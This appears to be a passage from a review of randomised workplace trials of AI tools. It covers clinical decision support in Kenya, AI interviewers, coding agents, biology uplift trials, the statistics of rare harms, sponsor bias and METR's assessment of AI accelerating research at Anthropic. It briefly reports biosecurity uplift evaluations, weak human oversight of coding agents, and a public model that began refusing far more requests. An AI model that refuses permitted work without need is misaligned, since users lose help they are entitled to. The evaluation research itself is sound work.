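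From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

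In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the comparison group's visits, so either their standard was strict or much of the care was poor.

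The physicians often disagreed. Two of them independently graded 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For diagnosis, they agreed on about two-thirds of visits, compared with the 57% expected by chance. Random disagreement tends to make a real effect look smaller, so it does not explain the improvement.

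A bigger concern is that the physicians had only the notes to go by, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. An officer who listened to a child's chest but did not write it down would look careless. If AI Consult prompted the officer to record it, the score would improve even though the child's care was the same. Errors in history-taking, where this effect seems most likely, fell by 32%.

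At first, clinicians ignored many warnings. Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could see when it would have shown a red warning. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then coached its clinicians, recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked on this measure. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In the first month, before the campaign, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda did not randomise the campaign, and it also fixed technical faults during that month, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

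Some of those faults appeared only in real clinics, and no test of GPT-4o on written cases would have revealed them. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and warnings arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda had to change its software and its staff's habits before the warnings could do much good.

The physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

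About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who were not (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

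Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the group with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and the tool had produced red warnings for both. The clinician in the comparison group could not see the warnings, and the researchers could not establish whether the clinician in the AI Consult group had seen them.

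### Trials that looked beyond the notes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of whether AI Consult helped patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases were failures.

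Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment matters because the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. But the estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

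The officers' notes improved again. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI Consult. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading text written by GPT-4o.

A study at two Nigerian clinics suggests that judging care from written notes can seriously overstate the benefit of AI assistance. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers feedback from a language model on their plans for each patient. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the plans made with AI. But physicians at the clinics, who saw the same patients in person, found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the workers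 detected significantly more illness. The fall in errors that Korom and colleagues measured at Penda may therefore overstate how much care improved there.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the red warnings. The experts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. A test of the model alone could have measured the quality of the warnings, but not how officers responded to them.

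Clinicians may also accept bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), many of the same researchers reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the tool. Physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. By comparison, clinicians changed their notes after seeing the tool's feedback in only 38% of all visits. Some clinicians may have planned the harmful treatment anyway, but there is no evidence in these figures that they filtered out dangerous suggestions. Penda's own audit of that version had found nothing unsafe in 100 randomly chosen cases. At the rate the later review found, the chance of seeing no harmful advice in 100 cases would have been less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers must have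 used different standards.

The University of Birmingham's announcement of the 2026 trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, called the tool safe. The paper reports only that the trial found no serious harm caused by the tool and was too small to rule out rare harms. Rare benefits are just as hard to count. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. One such case could matter more than hundreds of better-kept notes, but it would barely change a failure rate of 2%.

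### Hiring and code

Employers can see only some of their hiring mistakes. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment in which an AI agent interviewed some job applicants and human recruiters interviewed others. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, puts the main comparison at 53,660 applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Those hired were no less productive than workers hired after a human interview, and more of them stayed for at least a month. This is good evidence against a rise in bad hires. The same check is impossible for rejected applicants, because the employer never sees how well they would have worked.

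According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took twice as long to review the results as they did after interviews by colleagues.

Most evidence on errors in AI-assisted code comes from set tasks or from projects that chose their own tools. Borg (2025) had developers extend a web application with or without AI, then randomly assigned different developers to add features to the resulting code without AI. The experiment found no clear sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to build on. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a study of real projects in which code warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41% after developers adopted AI tools. Because AI use was not randomly assigned in that study, some of the increase may come from the kinds of projects that adopted the tools.

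Researchers can look for faults long after a change is accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days, drawing on 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. An experiment that tests one agent may therefore predict another agent's errors poorly. A randomised trial could use the same 90-day follow-up, which would catch some faults that reviewers had missed.

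There is even less field evidence on how well people supervise coding agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. This suggests that, in a workplace trial, asking supervisors how sure they are or counting the tests they run would not reveal which defects they missed. An employer could instead plant a few known defects in the agents' work and count how many the supervisors catch, as long as it removes the rest before they reach a customer.

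## What a field experiment must measure to support a safety judgement

Most workplace experiments are designed to measure output and provide evidence about harm only incidentally. A few recent trials focused on harm from the start, because their organisers wanted to help developers and governments decide whether an AI system was safe to release. The problems the organisers ran into are a useful guide for firms.

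### Trials already used in safety work

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests, and safety researchers worried that the models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether these abilities carried over to a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on biology tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

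Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and an analysis the researchers added afterwards suggests a modest benefit. These effects are much smaller than computer-based tests would suggest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%.

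One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, noted that four leading models came out while the trial was running, and that a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the organiser's estimate for one well-known biology benchmark. But it took four people more than a year, and the organiser thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The organiser also found the results hard to interpret, because they depend on the participants' skill with AI as well as on the models. For example, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

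*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that Amazon ran before releasing a model. The researchers decided in advance who counted as a non-expert, which threats to cover and how to judge whether the model's help was material. They confirmed a material effect in one of four areas, and the results informed decisions about safeguards and release.

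Even a well-run trial measures only how well users can do something with AI today. A safety team often needs to know how well they would do it a few years after launch, once they had practised. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse the two.

### Naming the harm in advance

A firm should decide what counts as harm before it sees any results, since it could otherwise pick a measure on which the tool happens to look safe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists 33 recommendations for such trials. It recommends that researchers name possible harms beforehand, including lost skill and over-reliance, and report all of them, not only the statistically significant ones. It also suggests watching for unequal dropout, because people may leave a trial when a tool makes their work worse.

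The insurer might define harm as a letter that tells a policyholder the wrong thing about whether a loss is covered. It must then check for such letters equally thoroughly in both groups. Suppose 20 letters in 1,000 are wrong whether or not the clerk has the tool. If a manager who is worried about the tool has auditors read half of the letters written with AI but only a tenth of the others, they will find about ten wrong letters per 1,000 in the first group and two in the second, and the tool will seem to make wrong letters five times as common.

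### How many cases a rare harm needs

A trial that is large enough to measure output may be much too small to measure harm. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates teams of programmers that start using AI at different times over a year. Twelve teams are enough to detect a change in how often they release software, but it takes about 48 to detect a change of about 4 percentage points in the share of releases that fail, and several hundred to find out whether that change depends on how capable a team is. The simulation assumes that teams record every failure correctly.

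Many serious harms are much rarer than failed releases, and a firm may see none at all. If each case has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 letters without a disastrous mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 letters without one.

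Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic to show that a clean record is good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones. If a model gives 520 harmless answers in a row, the odds that its harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of almost 14, but the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only 23%.

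An experiment has to do more than bound a rate, because clerks make disastrous mistakes without AI too. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, a firm needs:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in harms from 1 to 2 in 10,000 cases would require about 235,000 cases per group, with about 24 harms expected in the group without the tool and 47 in the group with it.

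| Rate of harm | Clean cases needed to show that the rate is lower | Cases per group needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million |

These figures treat every case as independent, but one careless worker can cause several harms. In Alibaba's trial of its customer service agent, workers handled about 1,050 chats each. If the correlation between the outcomes of one worker's cases is 0.001, the design effect is 1 + 1,049 × 0.001, or about 2.05, so the firm needs roughly 480,000 cases per group, from about 460 workers. When harm is this rare, even a correlation of 0.001 means that a small minority of workers cause most of it.

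A longer trial can't make up for having too few workers. With the same correlation, 100 clerks can never provide more information than 100,000 independent cases (100 ÷ 0.001), however many letters they write. With 100 clerks in each group, the insurer could run its experiment for decades and still be unlikely to detect the doubling. It would do better to randomise letters instead of clerks, even if clerks carry some habits over from one group of letters to the other.

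Someone also has to notice the harm. At 400,000 chats a day, Alibaba could collect 470,000 cases in just over a day. If an expert needed five minutes to check each case, checking them all would take about 39,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's work.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 letters from each group and finds 30 wrong letters without the tool and 40 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is poor evidence that the tool is safe. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 fewer wrong letters per 1,000 to 26 more, so the tool might have nearly doubled the number of mistakes. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to find a significant difference.

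A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The firm chooses a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept, and calls the tool "non-inferior" only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. If the insurer will accept at most 5 extra wrong letters per 1,000, its trial of 2,000 letters fails the test. Even if the tool had no effect on an error rate of 3%, the insurer would need about 18,000 letters per group for an 80% chance of passing. The right margin depends on how much harm to policyholders the insurer is willing to accept in exchange for faster letters, which can't be settled by statistics.

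A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening applied this test to a rare harm. The AI was a system that reads X-ray images, not a language model. It helped radiologists to spot tumours and decided which images needed one reader instead of the usual two. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI narrowly passed, because the researchers had set a margin of 20%, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20.

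With half as many women and the same rates, the upper end would have been about 1.34. The AI would then have failed the non-inferiority test, even though a conventional test would still have found no significant difference.

Experts disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about what AI causes, to prevent false findings. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, are more worried about missing a real danger. They recommend the usual threshold with 95% power, and lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes. To detect the rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 400,000 cases per group at the stricter threshold, compared with 235,000 at the usual one, so more trials would miss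 it. In a non-inferiority test, however, a stricter threshold makes it harder to declare a tool safe. It therefore makes sense to use a stricter threshold for claims of safety than for warnings of harm.

The biology trial shows why the size of the margin matters. The ratio of success with AI to success without it was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice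 as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold effect. Someone who accepts that estimate can take some comfort from the trial, at least about the models and novices it tested.

### Near misses and other warning signs

Because serious harms are rare, firms often count more frequent events instead, such as near misses. A wrong letter that a clerk catches before it goes out is a near miss, and these happen often enough to compare between groups. But a substitute is useful only if changes in it predict changes in the harm itself. Kaur points out that medicine already applies this condition to drug trials.

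The number of near misses can fall while harm rises. Suppose the insurer's tool makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 drafts. If clerks catch four of the five, the firm records four near misses, and one wrong letter reaches a policyholder. If the clerks trust the tool more a few months later and catch only two, the firm records half as many near misses, but three wrong letters go out. A manager who watches only the near misses will think the tool has become safer.

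Researchers may also choose a substitute simply because it is easy to measure. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) gives the example of health projects that measure whether people engage with health messages, because it is harder to measure whether their health improves.

The Swedish screening trial used a better substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. This was good evidence that the AI was not causing them to overlook many tumours. It could not show that fewer women would later develop interval cancers, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The final results also favoured AI but were much less certain. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but the range of uncertainty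 included an increase.

In the biology trial, progress through the intermediate steps was a more sensitive measure than completion of the core tasks. If future models become more helpful, the change will probably appear in this measure first. But the measure would overstate the danger if nearly everyone got stuck at the last step.

Planting known errors in drafts can be far more efficient than waiting for accidents. Kaur describes a test that would expose an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One clean result from that test is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. But clerks may be good at catching the errors that someone thought to plant and bad at catching the ones the model actually makes.

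### Which version, and compared with what

A safety claim applies to a particular system, so the firm has to record the model's version, its instructions, the tools it can use and its safety filters. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that while the team was designing its study, a public model had started refusing far more requests and the earlier version was no longer available. In the biology trial, participants with AI received two new models partway through.

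If an update reaches everyone with the tool at the same time, the comparison with the other group is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. Suppose the insurer's tool leads to 4 wrong letters in 100 for three months, then 2 in 100 for the three months after an update, for an average of 3. If clerks without the tool also get 3 in 100 wrong, the firm will conclude that the tool makes no difference, even though the old version increased errors and the new one reduces them.

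The comparison group has to match the decision that the firm is making:

| Decision | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Whether to introduce AI | The tools that staff use now |
| Whether to replace one model with another | The older model |
| Whether a safeguard works | The same model without the safeguard |
| How closely people should supervise an agent | The same agent with more or less supervision |

A firm can easily use the wrong comparison. Alibaba's trial, for example, could not show whether the agent's supervisors prevented any harm. A comparison with no AI may be impossible now that many workers refuse to give it up. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether the person using it adds anything. The insurer could do this safely by having the model answer copies of old letters without sending the replies.

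### Harm that spreads between groups

Interference between the groups can make a dangerous tool look safe. Suppose one team of reviewers checks letters from all 200 clerks. Clerks with the tool write more letters, so the reviewers have less time for each one and miss more mistakes in both groups. The tool therefore raises the comparison group's error rate too, so the measured difference understates the harm. If the number of wrong letters rises from 3 to 5 in 100 with the tool and from 3 to 4 in 100 without it, the experiment shows an increase of 1 in 100, but the true increase for letters written with the tool is 2 in 100.

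The insurer could avoid this by randomising whole teams, each with its own reviewers, but rare harms leave little statistical power to spare.

### How long to run the trial and when to stop

Workers' habits change, so a month-long trial may end before they stop checking the AI's output. Another of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed at the same task six months later. That could mean better use of the tool for a firm, but it also means that an early trial could underestimate the danger of misuse.

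Harm can also take a long time to discover. The Swedish researchers had to wait up to two years after each screening to count the interval cancers. If the insurer wrongly tells a policyholder that she is covered for floods, she may not find out until the next flood. The firm therefore needs to keep tracking outcomes for a period after the last letter, or use an audit to find the mistakes sooner.

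Before the trial starts, the firm should also decide what would make it stop. If it waits until bad results arrive, managers who like the tool may dismiss them as chance. But checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. A firm that checks five times at the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of seeing a significant difference when there is none. Medical researchers reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. They may also stop a trial after a single serious event if they can trace it to the treatment, because a clear causal link is better evidence than the number of events.

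The rule for stopping a trial should also cover good results, because a firm that stops as soon as output rises may never collect enough cases to measure harm. Microsoft ended its trial of GitHub Copilot early because the comparison group wanted the tool. That decision was understandable, but a safety trial that stopped for this reason would lose much of its value.

A decision to stop is only useful if the firm can act on it. The METR organiser recommends that AI companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

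### What these experiments cannot reach

People who intend to do harm won't sign up for an experiment, and participants will behave while someone is watching. Researchers who study misuse therefore recruit students or professionals as stand-ins and give them harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Either substitution may make the results misleading. For example, a student paid by the hour may give up much sooner than a determined attacker. One practitioner also warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no effect on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out an effect on other routes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on a stand-in task predict results on similar tasks. This is sensible, but researchers must still assume that the results extend to the dangerous task, which nobody can ethically test.

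Field experiments cannot measure the risk of catastrophe. No one should run a trial that might cause one, and a trial that passed without one would be weak evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 cases without harm could not halve the odds that a system is twice as harmful as an acceptable one.

The arithmetic also assumes that failures are independent, but a flaw in a shared model can affect every user at once. Suppose the insurer's tool misreads a clause about earthquakes. In an ordinary year, hardly anyone asks about the clause, and hundreds of thousands of letters go out without a problem. After an earthquake, every clerk sends the same wrong answer in the same week. More letters from quiet years would not have revealed the flaw, but a few test questions about earthquakes might have.

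A firm's experiment also misses most harm to outsiders. Schwartz and colleagues use the term third-order effects for broader changes that result from AI's role in society. For example, if most insurers adopt the same model and it wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, policyholders can no longer switch to a company that would pay. A trial at one insurer can't detect this, because its competitors are still making their own decisions.

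A field experiment needs a system that people can already use at work, so it comes too late to inform the first decision about release. A firm can still test a model before its staff use it by running it without showing them the output, as Penda Health did for its comparison group. An insurer, for example, could compare a model's unsent drafts with the letters its clerks wrote, although this would not show how clerks would use the drafts.

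### When the model has already been replaced

The most common objection to these trials is that the results apply to a model nobody uses any more. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its main result appeared in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of its software, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024.

The METR organiser proposes running large trials about every six months, or one continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Developers would use benchmarks for each release and the trials to check whether the benchmarks are still predictive. The organiser acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and if a few months of higher risk are tolerable. The first condition fails if the company has published the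 model's weights, because it can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

A firm can also randomise each update for a few weeks, giving half its staff the new version first. This is much easier than taking AI away, but small losses can add up across updates. If the insurer accepts any update that adds no more than 5 wrong letters per 1,000, six updates that each add 5 would all pass, and together they would double the error rate from 30 to 60 per 1,000. The firm should also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the error rate it accepted at the start, using the same audit each time.

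Researchers can compare models on stored cases when the input is the same for every version. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions of the screening software on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but also to more of the women who turned out not to have cancer. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which matter most for the Swedish result. This suggests that the update did not make the software worse at spotting those cancers, but the comparison can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

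Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's effect on people from its benchmark scores, using data from earlier trials. There are still too few comparable trials for such predictions to be reliable, and the biology trial shows how far benchmark scores and results with people can differ.

Findings about people may last longer than findings about a particular model. Penda's clinicians ignored many warnings until managers coached them, and Alibaba's workers did badly when they took over chats with customers who were already upset. The next model update is unlikely to fix either problem. But a better model can change how people supervise it. The insurer's clerks have a reason to keep looking when they find a mistake in one draft out of 20. If they catch 80% of mistakes then, the insurer should not assume that they will still catch 80% when only one draft in 500 is wrong.

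## Who runs the experiment and who can check it

To run a workplace experiment, researchers need a firm to assign the tool at random and share its records, and the firm with the best records is often the one that sells the tool. Three of the four researchers on the Microsoft 365 Copilot study worked at Microsoft Research, and Dillon and colleagues report that Microsoft's marketing team recruited the participating firms. Alibaba employees co-wrote both papers on Alibaba's customer service. OpenAI funded the first Penda Health study, and Google paid for the trial with patent lawyers.

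### What a firm's involvement can bias

Most of the studies would not exist without this access. Microsoft's software was already in use at all 66 firms, so the researchers could compare everyone on the same measures. A university team would have needed 66 separate agreements and its own way of recording the work.

Company authors have also published unwelcome results. Researchers at Microsoft found no saving in meeting time, and researchers at Alibaba reported that the assistant seemed to worsen the service given by the best-rated workers. Bias is more likely to come from choosing which firms to study, which records to use and which results to publish, and readers of a finished paper cannot easily check those choices.

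All the firms in the Copilot study were large and wanted to adopt the tool early. They also chose which of their workers took part, and Dillon and colleagues warn that the firms may have picked workers likely to be enthusiastic. The estimate is sound for those workers, but a less interested firm that buys the tool later may gain less.

Hunt Allcott (2015) measured this kind of bias in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. The American company Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and utilities tested the reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started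 with heavy energy users, who responded more than the customers they added later.

The same pattern may appear when AI suppliers start with keen firms, and repeating the experiment ten times among such firms would not reveal it. The bias could also be smaller or go in the opposite direction, because early users have a less developed tool and less practice with it.

A supplier's records also limit which outcomes a study can measure. Microsoft's researchers did not see the content of anyone's work, which protected the workers' privacy but meant that nobody could tell whether an email written faster contained a mistake. A study can miss errors this way even if no one wants to hide them.

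Firms may also publish only their successes. Suppose a tool raises output by 4%, and many firms test it in trials with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If only the firms that find a statistically significant gain publish, about one trial in six will appear, and the average published gain will be 10%. The published evidence would then overstate the effect by a factor of two and a half, even if every paper were honest.

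Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 human uplift studies with the people who ran them. These interviewees did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons. The unpublished share may be higher inside AI companies, but only one person from industry responded to the interviewers' repeated invitations.

### The materials science paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a randomised rollout of an AI tool for discovering materials at an American company with over 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

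These results would have been unusually valuable because they concerned skilled scientists and measured inventions and products rather than completed tasks. *Nature* covered the paper, and the author submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In a version of their study dated 6 May 2025, Dillon and colleagues listed it among a small number of early studies in real workplaces.

Ten days later MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), in which it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanked in a footnote, had taken their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT told the author to ask the preprint server to withdraw the paper. When he did not, MIT asked the server to mark it as withdrawn and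 also contacted the journal.

MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, but it described its public statement as a step to "mitigate the effects of misconduct" and said the author was no longer at the university. The statement does not establish which parts of the experiment took place, if any, but in it Acemoglu and Autor wrote that nobody should rely on the findings.

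The doubts began in January 2025, when a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the tool worked and how a lab he had never heard of had made such gains. The economists could not find out, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, one blogger recalls noticing the lack of materials science expertise in the paper but missing more serious warning signs.

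A materials scientist reviewing the work would probably have raised those questions sooner, but the most direct check was to ask the company. A firm that wants to stay anonymous in print can still confirm privately to a journal editor that it ran an experiment and supplied the data. A university can ask to see the signed data agreement before a student circulates the results.

Rerunning the author's analysis would have been a weaker check, because false data can reproduce a published table perfectly. To rule that out, whoever reruns it has to get the data straight from the firm. Advance registration would not have proved that the experiment took place either, because registries do not verify this, and researchers often receive the data only after a rollout has finished.

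### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Other researchers go inside the company and look at its data themselves. In 2026 METR staff spent over eleven weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

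METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress, without randomisation or a comparison group, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the result.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this is a guess. A randomised experiment could have estimated AI's effect on particular tasks or teams, but not easily its effect on a whole company's progress.

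Readers can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's findings, but it could redact sensitive information within agreed categories and decided what belonged in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

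The redactions matter because the published evidence leaves a wide range of possibilities. METR's main benchmark analysis gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, is also missing. Even Cotra (2026), a METR employee who wrote about the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had not seen the unredacted report.

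METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

METR's published findings are good evidence that it was free to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

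### Safeguards and their limits

When researchers register a trial before it starts, they publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how. Readers can then see whether the researchers switched to a more flattering outcome or never reported the trial. The plan for the patent lawyers' trial, for example, shows that the researchers had allowed for far more participants than took part. But a plan to "measure productivity" leaves almost every choice open, and a firm that wants to hide a failure can choose not to register the trial.

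Researchers also need a right to publish, guaranteed before anybody sees the results. The firm can reasonably ask for time to remove customers' names and trade secrets. Someone other than the firm should settle disputes about what counts as a secret, and the contract can name results that the firm may never remove. For instance, the contract might let an insurer withhold the number of letters it sends, but not the difference in error rates between clerks with and without the tool.

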